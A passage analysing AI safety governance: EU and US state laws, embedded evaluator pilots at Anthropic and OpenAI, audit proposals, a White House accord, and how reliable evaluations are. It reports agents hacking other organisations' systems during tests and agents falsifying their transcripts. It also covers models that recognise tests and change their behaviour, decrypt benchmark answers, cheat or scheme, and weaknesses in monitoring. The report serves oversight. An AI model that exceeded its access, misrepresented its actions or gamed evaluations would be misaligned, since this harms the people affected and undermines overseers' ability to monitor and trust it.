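People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that another possible route is to treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Code slightly supports this argument, because both companies agreed in it to assess risks during development as well as after release. But the Code is a way of showing compliance with the Act and can't extend the Act to activities that the law exempts. Some of the riskiest testing now happens before release, so how much of it the AI Office can supervise will depend on whether the Act covers internal research.

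### Three state laws

California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold.

California requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. California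 therefore receives some information about unreleased models without having to decide when a model reaches the market.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's more closely. Legislators then dropped a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, leaving duties that are mostly about disclosure.

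| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main companies covered | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
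| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's deadline is shorter, but what counts as an incident matters just as much. California counts a loss of control if it causes death or injury. It counts deception if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls, the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that hurts nobody might not meet either condition, whereas the European Code counts a serious cybersecurity breach as an incident.

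The penalties are also small by European standards. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. A company of that size would probably worry more about the publicity from a state lawsuit than about the fine.

Like the other two laws, Illinois' SB 315, from 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, which must explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. It adds a requirement that each company hire a third party every year for an independent audit of its compliance with these requirements. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists SB 315 with the European Code among the regulatory requirements that involve third parties.

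An audit of this kind could show that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, which outsiders have struggled to establish. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, and doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough or test any models. The European Code, by contrast, requires outsiders to test models but requires outside assurance about a company's wider procedures only "as appropriate".

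### Rules built from company practice

Much of this was familiar to the companies, because the Code turned their capability thresholds into risk tiers and their system cards into more detailed Model Reports. The rules and company policies overlap so much that METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines the Code, SB 53 and the common elements of company policies into one sample document for an imaginary developer.

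The case for basing the laws on company practice is that the rules are workable, because legislators knew that at least some developers could carry out the steps and companies had staff who knew how. The laws also make it harder for companies to abandon a promise quietly. California can penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, and one that changes its framework significantly must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

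This approach also lets companies shape the standard they are judged by. California's rule gives them a reason to promise less, because a company can break a commitment to pause but not a statement that it "may consider" pausing. The European Code defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as best, so the standard would fall if they all became less careful.

The Code has some protection against this. It often requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, and it includes several duties that companies had avoided. Company policies contain many exceptions for outside testing. OpenAI, for example, promises it only "when available and feasible", while the Code requires it unless one of the two exceptions applies. The Code also requires every signatory to look for dangers not listed in advance, an area where most companies scored badly when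 Stelling and colleagues graded them.

The objection is strongest where companies set their own limits for acceptable risk. Legislators could hardly have copied a better standard, because no company had a precise one and nobody knows how to measure most of these risks well. But the AI Office doesn't have to accept a company's limits. It can read the justification in the Model Report, test the model with employee-level access and ask for stronger safeguards if it finds a serious risk. Its first cases will show whether it is willing to overrule a company's judgement about risk or will mainly check that the paperwork is complete.

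## Embedded assessments and external audits of AI companies

The new laws in Europe and US states give outside evaluators a larger role, but most evaluators still test a model through an interface and see little of the company that runs it. In 2026, two developers allowed embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Some researchers also want regular audits, in which outsiders check a whole company's claims and practices against agreed standards.

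### What an interface can't show

Testing a model through an interface can show that it is able to break into a network, but not whether the developer would notice if it did so while the company was using it. That depends on which actions the company monitors, what the model can access and who responds to an alarm.

OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and colleagues, points out that the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. High average coverage gives little assurance if the exceptions include the most dangerous work. An outsider with access only to the model could not have found this gap.

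Evaluators who see only the finished model can also miss problems that arise during training. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be taking a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may later stop stating such thoughts, so the released version can look better than an earlier one without being safer. A company's own checks can fail too. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model called Hacker-Opus, although it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

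These concerns led to support for embedded assessments after the accidents of summer 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached other organisations' systems during internal tests. Outsiders had barely examined the controls meant to contain the models.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the first pilot in March 2026, before those accidents became public. One of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The researcher found several vulnerabilities that were new to Anthropic, some that left agents' activity unmonitored and others that made the monitors unreliable at recognising harmful behaviour. Anthropic fixed one vulnerability within 24 hours of METR identifying it.

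METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A remote tester would probably have missed it, which is good evidence that the deeper access helped.

The pilot was narrow, however. METR's public report doesn't mention any test of what happened after a monitor raised an alarm, such as whether a person reviewed it in time to prevent harm. The researcher also didn't test whether Anthropic could contain its agents. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had got into three organisations' live systems because test environments were badly configured. A good report on one safeguard is therefore weak evidence about the others.

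### Six days at OpenAI

In the second pilot, in July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI models that might be misaligned, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the Hugging Face incident. They planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to answer questions and fill gaps in early versions of the report.

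The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to analyse. This was far too much for a small team to read, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The AI analysis cost about $400,000. One of the main motives it identified in the models was to understand how the program that scored them worked.

OpenAI did not let the investigators query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, so they depended on the company to supply the evidence. An estimated 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had used techniques that made the record differ from what they had done.

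OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The published report explains the limits on access and how much the redactions matter, so readers can judge how far to trust it. But the pilot is stronger evidence that outsiders can help explain an accident than that they could have prevented it.

### Seven questions to settle in advance

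In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, published the most complete plan for making such visits routine. They organise it around seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before work begins.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can do and reach; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
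| How do they gather information? | Direct access to systems; staff; documents | All three, with the same access as comparable employees |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they finish; continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments happen? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | If a continuous presence isn't yet feasible, on a schedule and after important events |
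| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand |
| What do evaluators publish? | Nothing; a notice that the review happened; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board or a similar body; a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and later a government body in extreme cases |

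The three sources of information are useful because evaluators can check them against each other. An evaluator might read in a document that monitors catch most bad behaviour, learn from an engineer that the company tested them only against weak attacks, and then try a stronger attack.

The standard for access is also much clearer than the European Code of Practice's standard of "appropriate" access. Evaluators should see whatever the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see. If evaluators ask for more, the company should either agree or explain its specific reason for refusing. An evaluator can dispute a specific reason more easily than a general judgement about what is appropriate.

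The most demanding recommendation is that evaluators stay at the company continuously. Companies change their models, tools and monitors so often that a finding may soon be out of date, and a team with a fixed end date has a reason to ignore an unexpected problem in its last week. The OpenAI investigation supports the recommendation, since two days would not have been enough. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic visits only as a temporary measure. Surprise inspections could show how a company behaves when it hasn't prepared, but a developer would struggle to arrange vetting and secure devices at short notice. Evaluators already in the building need less of that preparation.

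Developers could redact sensitive information from the published report but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions, and the company would publish its reasons for rejecting any recommendation. The plan also discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block an entire report. It might attract reluctant companies, but if a developer used it, the public would learn only that a review had taken place and might wrongly take that as a good sign. Charnock and colleagues were right to leave the clause out of their final recommendations.

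### Audits and four levels of assurance

The broader proposal came first, in January 2026, when *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) called for "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also compare a company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Miles Brundage of AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, led the work. Contributors included staff from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out such audits, so some of them have both experience of the problem and a stake in the proposal.

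The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or user data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its leaders make safety decisions, so two companies with the same model could get very different results.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

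| Level | What auditors do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company, and mainly assess particular systems | The best of current practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risk across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Take less on trust, until at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

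The levels are useful because "independently audited" could otherwise mean anything from a week of prompting to a full investigation. They measure confidence in the audit, not the company's safety, so a thorough AAL-2 audit could find that a developer is dangerous. Neither pilot covered enough of a company to count as an AAL-2 audit. The OpenAI investigation also helps explain why AAL-4 is so far away, since nobody can rule out deception when a tenth of the record is missing.

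Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, do extra reviews after a major release or accident, and use automated checks for things that change daily. This would require fewer staff than keeping a full team on site, but a company could make an important change that the automated checks weren't designed to detect.

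They also worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Their main remedy is an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms, and the government would approve its standards. To create demand for good audits, they suggest requiring audits for government contracts and settling how far insurance covers damage caused by AI.

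### The case for internal auditors

Companies can also have an internal audit function, a permanent team of employees who check whether the company's controls work. The team reports to the board, which keeps it independent of the managers who run those controls. Most frontier developers had apparently done little to set up internal audit by late 2025, when seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero on it.

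Internal auditors already know how the company's systems work and have access to them, so using them doesn't expose the company's secrets to an outside organisation's staff. If an outside evaluator finds a problem in March, internal auditors can check every month afterwards whether managers have fixed it. If they do the routine work well, the few qualified outsiders can spend their time on the hardest questions.

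Internal auditors also report bad news to the board. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face incident, while executives pushed for faster testing. Internal auditors might also have misjudged the danger, but their job would have included telling the board about the dispute.

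A company pays its internal evaluators and can fire them, so they are a poor substitute for outside evaluators when the board itself wants a product released. Internal teams are most useful as a source of evidence that outsiders can then test.

### The chief executives' promises

After the OpenAI investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which commits their companies to much less.

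Under Amodei's terms, Anthropic could redact material that is sensitive for security, legal or commercial reasons, or confidential to others, but could not redact findings just because they are unfavourable. This limit is valuable, but a company can still keep a conclusion and remove much of the evidence for it, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment of its research.

That assessment and Anthropic's published rules on evaluators' independence suggest that the company is acting on the idea. But a single assessment, however deep, doesn't provide the continuing scrutiny that Amodei promised.

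### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed an accord at the White House called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. In practice, each company promises to:

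1. set up strong internal controls that track its models' abilities and alignment and stop them from hacking other systems;
2. have its own staff monitor the models, with enough authority to do so properly;
3. bring in an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work;
4. create a board committee to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors.

Boards should find the structure familiar, because large companies oversee their accounts in a similar way. The auditor in the third step, like the one who performs the annual audit in Illinois law, doesn't have to assess whether the controls are strict enough.

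The accord is voluntary, but *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line that leaves open the possibility that the steps will become law "over time". Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, responded that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

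Companies have some reason to police each other, since one developer's accident can bring regulation for all of them. But a rival can't easily see inside another company's test environment, and it may prefer to keep quiet about failures its own systems share.

The Super Intelligence Force began work in October. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The force adopted its charter in mid-October and told developers to report incidents.

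The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the task force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the list that the White House published:

| By the end of | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Give some of its own staff the job of watching over model safety; engage an outside auditor; publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
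| January 2027 | Apply minimum standards of its own for those controls; try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

By 6 December, none of the accord's deadlines had arrived, so it had not yet obliged any company to show results. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, then wait a long time for its first report. The deadline also leaves companies only four weeks to hire an auditor, about as long as the European Code suggests for a public call for evaluators, though they had known since September that they would need an auditor.

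### Why bank examiners are different

Charnock and colleagues compare embedded evaluators with inspectors in older industries. In the United States, bank supervisors are continuously present at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and at least two inspectors work permanently at each nuclear power plant. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, the bank must give inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems.

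These examples are good evidence that a company can admit outsiders without giving up its secrets or halting its work. They are much weaker evidence that embedded evaluators can make an unwilling company safer, because bank and nuclear inspectors have legal authority. A bank can't turn its examiner away after a critical report, whereas METR can enter Anthropic or OpenAI only by agreement. If the company ignores its advice, METR can do little beyond publishing whatever the company hasn't redacted.

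An American slaughterhouse can't process animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. AI developers face no similar requirement to stop a training run when an evaluator is absent.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary access could also expose a cooperative developer to lawsuits and bad publicity while protecting one that refuses. They propose that evaluators eventually take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body, but this helps only if that body has the power to act. The European Commission can demand employee-level access and impose fines where the AI Act applies, but the US testing centre has no comparable powers.

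Financial auditors are a closer match for the White House accord because they are private firms that their clients hire. However, US law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, and a separate board oversees the auditors. The accord provides for auditors but does not legally require companies to be audited.

### Secrets, cost and independence

Developers' most obvious objection concerns intellectual property. An evaluator who works in the office may overhear plans unrelated to the assessment or learn methods that a competitor would value. Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, logged and limited access, separate work areas, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival. They also argue that on-site work can be safer than remote access because the company doesn't have to expose login details over the internet.

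They also suggest that evaluators under strict rules might leak less than the company's own employees, some of whom can move straight to a competitor. This is plausible for individuals, but an evaluation organisation can work for several rivals in the same year, as METR did in 2026. Using a separate team for each company would reduce this risk but require more people.

Legal exposure is harder to remove. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, so its lawyers have a reason to worry about what an investigator writes down. Evaluators can promise to warn the company about such demands and to seek confidential treatment, but the court may refuse. Charnock and colleagues respond that developers will largely have to accept this risk, since outside evaluation is partly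 meant to find impropriety. They are right, but their answer will appeal less to a company deciding whether to volunteer than to the public.

Embedded assessments burden evaluators more than developers. A developer has to set up a laptop and permissions for the outsider, much as it would for a new employee. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and preventing one such accident would pay for many assessments. But METR's researcher needed three weeks to test part of one company's monitoring, almost a quarter of the time between quarterly reports. Covering all three recommended areas at several companies would take many more people with rare skills. Until evaluators can hire them, embedded work will probably draw staff away from pre-deployment testing, where outsiders already have too little time.

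Independence may be the hardest problem, because the usual ways of protecting it conflict with the need for expertise. Evaluators who stay for years learn the systems but may grow friendly with the staff, while frequent rotation keeps them at a distance but wastes what they have learned. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who don't work at the developer periodically review the findings. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, supports embedded assessments if evaluators control their own reports, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid major commercial ties and any payment that depends on the result.

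Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, which gives an auditor that wants the contract again next year a reason to be lenient. Established audit firms have noticed the problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless auditors could undercut careful ones. Desai's company sells AI assurance and the second commentary is also by a working auditor, so both have a commercial interest in strict entry rules, but the danger is real. METR avoids this conflict of interest by taking no payment for its evaluations, though a nonprofit funded by donations would struggle to keep permanent teams at six companies. Brundage and colleagues want rules that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and new ways to pay for audits. Both changes would be easier to introduce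 before the companies and their first auditors settle into a routine.

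## How the arrangements compare and whether testing changes decisions

The seven arrangements resemble each other in what they test for and differ most in who can act on the results.

| Case | Who tests | Who pays | Access | Timing | What becomes public | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Its own staff | Donors; companies supply free access and computing credits | Usually an interface, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Mostly just before release | Reports that the company may review | The company |
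| Anthropic | Company staff, with some outside reviewers | Anthropic | Full | During development and before release | System cards and redacted risk reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Company staff, with some outside testers | OpenAI | Full | Before release and, since 2026, during training and before staff use | System cards | The chief executive, whom the board can overrule |
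| UK AISI | Government staff | UK taxpayers | Whatever companies agree to | Before and after release | Selected results and overall trends | The company |
| CAISI | US government staff | US taxpayers | Whatever companies agree to, often with reduced safeguards | Before and after release | Mainly tests of Chinese models | The company |
| EU and state laws | Companies; in the EU, also outside testers and the Commission | Mostly companies | For the Commission, the same as employees have | In the EU, during development and before release | Safety policies and summaries of risk | The company, or the Commission where the AI Act applies |
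| Embedded assessments and audits | Outsiders working inside the company | Donors, for METR's visits; companies, under the White House accord | Close to an employee's | During internal use or after an incident | Redacted reports | The company |

Nearly all the testers check whether a model can help people with weapons, whether it can hack, and whether it shows signs that it might escape control. They publish less than they know. Outside the EU, the developer decides how much of a model outsiders can see.

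Outsiders have gained much more access since 2023 but very little power over releases. An embedded evaluator sees far more than METR's staff saw of GPT-4 but is no more able to stop a release. The European Commission is the only outside tester with a legal power to hold a model back, but had not used it by early December 2026. The US administration did require Anthropic to suspend access to one model, but officials acted at their own discretion, not through the testing centre.

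### Why the arrangements grew alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field come to resemble each other even when this doesn't make them work better. Governments and other powerful bodies push organisations into the same form, by law or by informal pressure. Organisations that are unsure what to do copy others that seem successful. People who share the same training and professional contacts bring the same idea of good practice to each place they work.

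Law explains only part of the similarity, because it came late. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025, two months before the EU's Code of Practice appeared. METR still counted twelve that December. Informal pressure mattered more at the start. The British government asked companies for such policies in 2023, and sixteen companies promised one in Seoul. The laws probably matter most now in discouraging companies from dropping their policies.

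There are clear signs that companies copied each other's frameworks. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of Meta's framework, under which the company would release a "moderate" risk model with safeguards, not release a "high" risk one, and stop developing a "critical" risk one. OpenAI had published almost the same scheme in December 2023. Meta has since rewritten its framework, which *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) lists under its new title, the Superintelligence Scaling Framework. But companies copied the outline more readily than the demanding parts. Stelling and colleagues found that most could have scored far higher by adopting their rivals' best practices.

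Shared people and advice seem to explain the content best. METR first proposed such policies and has since piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also gives technical help to the European AI Office and works with the UK institute, whose software it uses. Staff move between evaluators and companies. When a developer, an evaluator and a regulator agree on what to test, they may therefore be repeating one community's view instead of confirming it independently, and they can share its blind spots. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute all found that agents under test had reached real people or systems.

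### Formal procedures and real decisions

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt a procedure because outsiders expect it, and gain trust from it whether or not it improves their work. If the procedure gets in the way, they keep it officially but carry on working as before, which sociologists call decoupling. Meyer and Rowan expected such organisations to avoid close inspection, since an inspector might notice that they weren't following the procedure.

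The wording of company policies leaves plenty of room for this. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) sorts OpenAI's text by what it demands, encourages, allows or refuses. It finds that the framework calls for evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks, encourages the release of models with "medium" abilities, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones. OpenAI could therefore ignore its test results without breaking its own rules, though the paper doesn't show that it does. Stelling and colleagues concede that published documents can't show whether companies keep their commitments.

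The companies' behaviour gives mixed evidence of decoupling between procedures and decisions. Anthropic built expensive safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because its policy made them a condition of release, so in that case the policy did affect what the company did. Nine months later it withdrew its promise to stop, which had never yet forced it to do so. Then it held back Mythos Preview, although no threshold in its policy covered hacking. So decisions can also depart from a procedure because managers are more careful than it requires. That reflects well on the managers, but it means outsiders can't predict the next decision from the written rules.

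Both leading companies have also let in outside inspectors. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, seven months after a similar exercise at Anthropic. A company whose monitoring was only for show would have little reason to invite them, but both companies chose their inspectors and agreed the terms. How companies respond to the Commission, which can now inspect without an invitation, will be better evidence.

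### What a score can show

A company that follows its test results will still make bad decisions if those results are misleading. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world.

Part of the gap comes from tests that don't measure what their names suggest. Many use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer by a shortcut. Behaviour also changes with the setting. In one experiment, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Testers also can't foresee every use. Some models refused a harmful request but answered it when the user put it in the past tense.

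The format of a test can greatly change the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested five models on 220 questions, 160 of them about safety, once with a list of possible answers and once without.

| Subject | With answer options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Not flattering the user | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| General knowledge, for comparison | 85.4% | 76.2% |

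Measured safety changed by about 5 to 20 points when the multiple-choice options were removed, though the models themselves hadn't become safer. Some of the difference may come from the grading, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and another AI model graded the open ones. Either way, a reader who sees a single percentage in a system card can't tell how much it depends on the way the model was tested.

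Gringras also ran a much larger experiment on the software that developers put around a model, with 60,112 scored answers from six models. Two of the three designs made almost no difference on average. The third, which split each question among several copies of the model, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, largely because most of the copies no longer saw the answer options. Its effect varied widely between models. On the flattery questions, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points while Llama 4's rose by 18.8. Gringras concludes that no single combined safety score should decide whether a company releases a model. The experiments covered bias, flattery, truthfulness and needless refusals. They don't show how much format matters in the weapons and hacking tests that company thresholds rely on, though it may affect those too.

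### Models that recognise a test

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues worried that a model might behave well only while someone was testing it. Models can now often tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models a mixture of 746 tests and real conversations and asked which were which. It measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen conversation, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level in a few months.

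Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, which doesn't show that a model would consider this unprompted. Other evidence suggests that some do. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the web-research benchmark it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that they recognized a test, and found them in about 26% of the problems on a coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations.

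It is harder to say what recognition does to behaviour, because the experiments point in different directions:

- **Better behaviour in tests.** In one set-up designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. A single added line, which said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, cut this to 7%, according to peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The same line barely affected the previous version. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and the author calls it tentative.
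- **Worse behaviour in tests.** Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests at OpenAI with similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose of the test moved its score substantially, in opposite directions.
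- **A link without a clear cause.** In simulated robot control, *SayDo* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, or the runs that looked like tests may have been easier to handle safely.

The effect has no constant direction, so testers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. They have to measure it for each model and each kind of test, and companies don't yet do this consistently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that awareness of being tested shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The system card gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse. *A Calibrated Instrument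 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

Tests for deception have weaknesses besides recognition. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the UK institute criticised many of them for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses or control conditions.

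Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a way to work out which conclusions survive. They define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of some behaviour in tests minus the rate in ordinary use:

*ED* = *P*(test) − *P*(use)

In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the highest acceptable rate in use is 10%. Suppose other evidence suggests that test conditions suppress scheming by 20 points. Then *ED* is −20 points, and the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%. The model passes the test, but its rate in use is far over the 10% limit. Running the same test more often wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would only measure the 5% more precisely.

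Test results are most reliable when they show that a model can do something dangerous. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it can break into that network, whether or not it recognised the test. A low score on a hacking test needs more caution, because the model may have performed below its ability. Claims about how often a model misbehaves are also weaker, and a claim that misbehaviour stays below some limit may be false.

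### The case against evaluations

The most thorough attack on AI safety evaluation as a whole comes from people who share its concern about catastrophe. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI companies* is an essay by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for laws against developing superintelligence. The essay ends by suggesting that donors fund ControlAI instead of evaluators, so its author has a stake in the dispute, but the arguments still deserve an answer on their merits.

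The essay begins with Apollo Research's published plan for how its work would reduce risk. The plan assumes that regulations will require outside audits, and action when an audit finds something worrying. According to the essay, no such regulations exist, and outside testing has never led to a model being blocked, delayed or constrained. Evaluators have meanwhile drawn money and talent away from campaigns for the rules their own work depends on.

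It next argues that companies should have to prove their research is safe before they continue, because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction and disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it. Evaluators instead let development go ahead until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous, which leaves the burden of proof on the public and its representatives. The UK institute itself says that its tests can't establish that a model is safe.

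The essay also argues that evaluators aren't independent. Companies decide who gets access, when, and under what confidentiality terms, and the author reports hearing from insiders that they can't criticise a company publicly without losing access. Evaluators and companies also hire from the same small circle.

In the comments under the essay, one reader pointed out that regulations already exist in the EU (the AI Act), California, New York, Texas and South Korea, and thought evaluators had helped to get such laws passed. Another noted that the EU's Code calls for outside testing. Others argued that legislators find it easier to require a test that somebody already knows how to run. The commenter who had listed the laws compared this with American drug regulation, which required companies to prove that a drug was both safe and effective only from 1962, after a public scandal and decades of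 weaker rules. The same commenter responded to concerns about independence by saying that financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee, because expertise is rare, and that critics should judge evaluators by their work rather than their connections. Another reader replied that a competent evaluator from outside the circle would still be very valuable.

The objection about missing rules is much weaker now that the EU requires testing. But Apollo's other assumption, that action must follow a worrying result, is only partly true, because under the EU's Code each company decides which risks are acceptable.

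The argument about the burden of proof is right about many outside tests but wrong about testing in general. The Code makes a company explain to the regulator why a model's risks are acceptable, and a safety case would do the same more rigorously. Both need test results as evidence. However, if nobody can yet trust a test that finds no misbehaviour, a company can't honestly show that the risks are acceptable for a model capable of serious harm. By the essay's reasoning, that would be a reason to stop. Most evaluators treat it as a reason to improve the tests and contain the model in the meantime. Their position is much easier to defend when containment works than it was in the summer of 2026.

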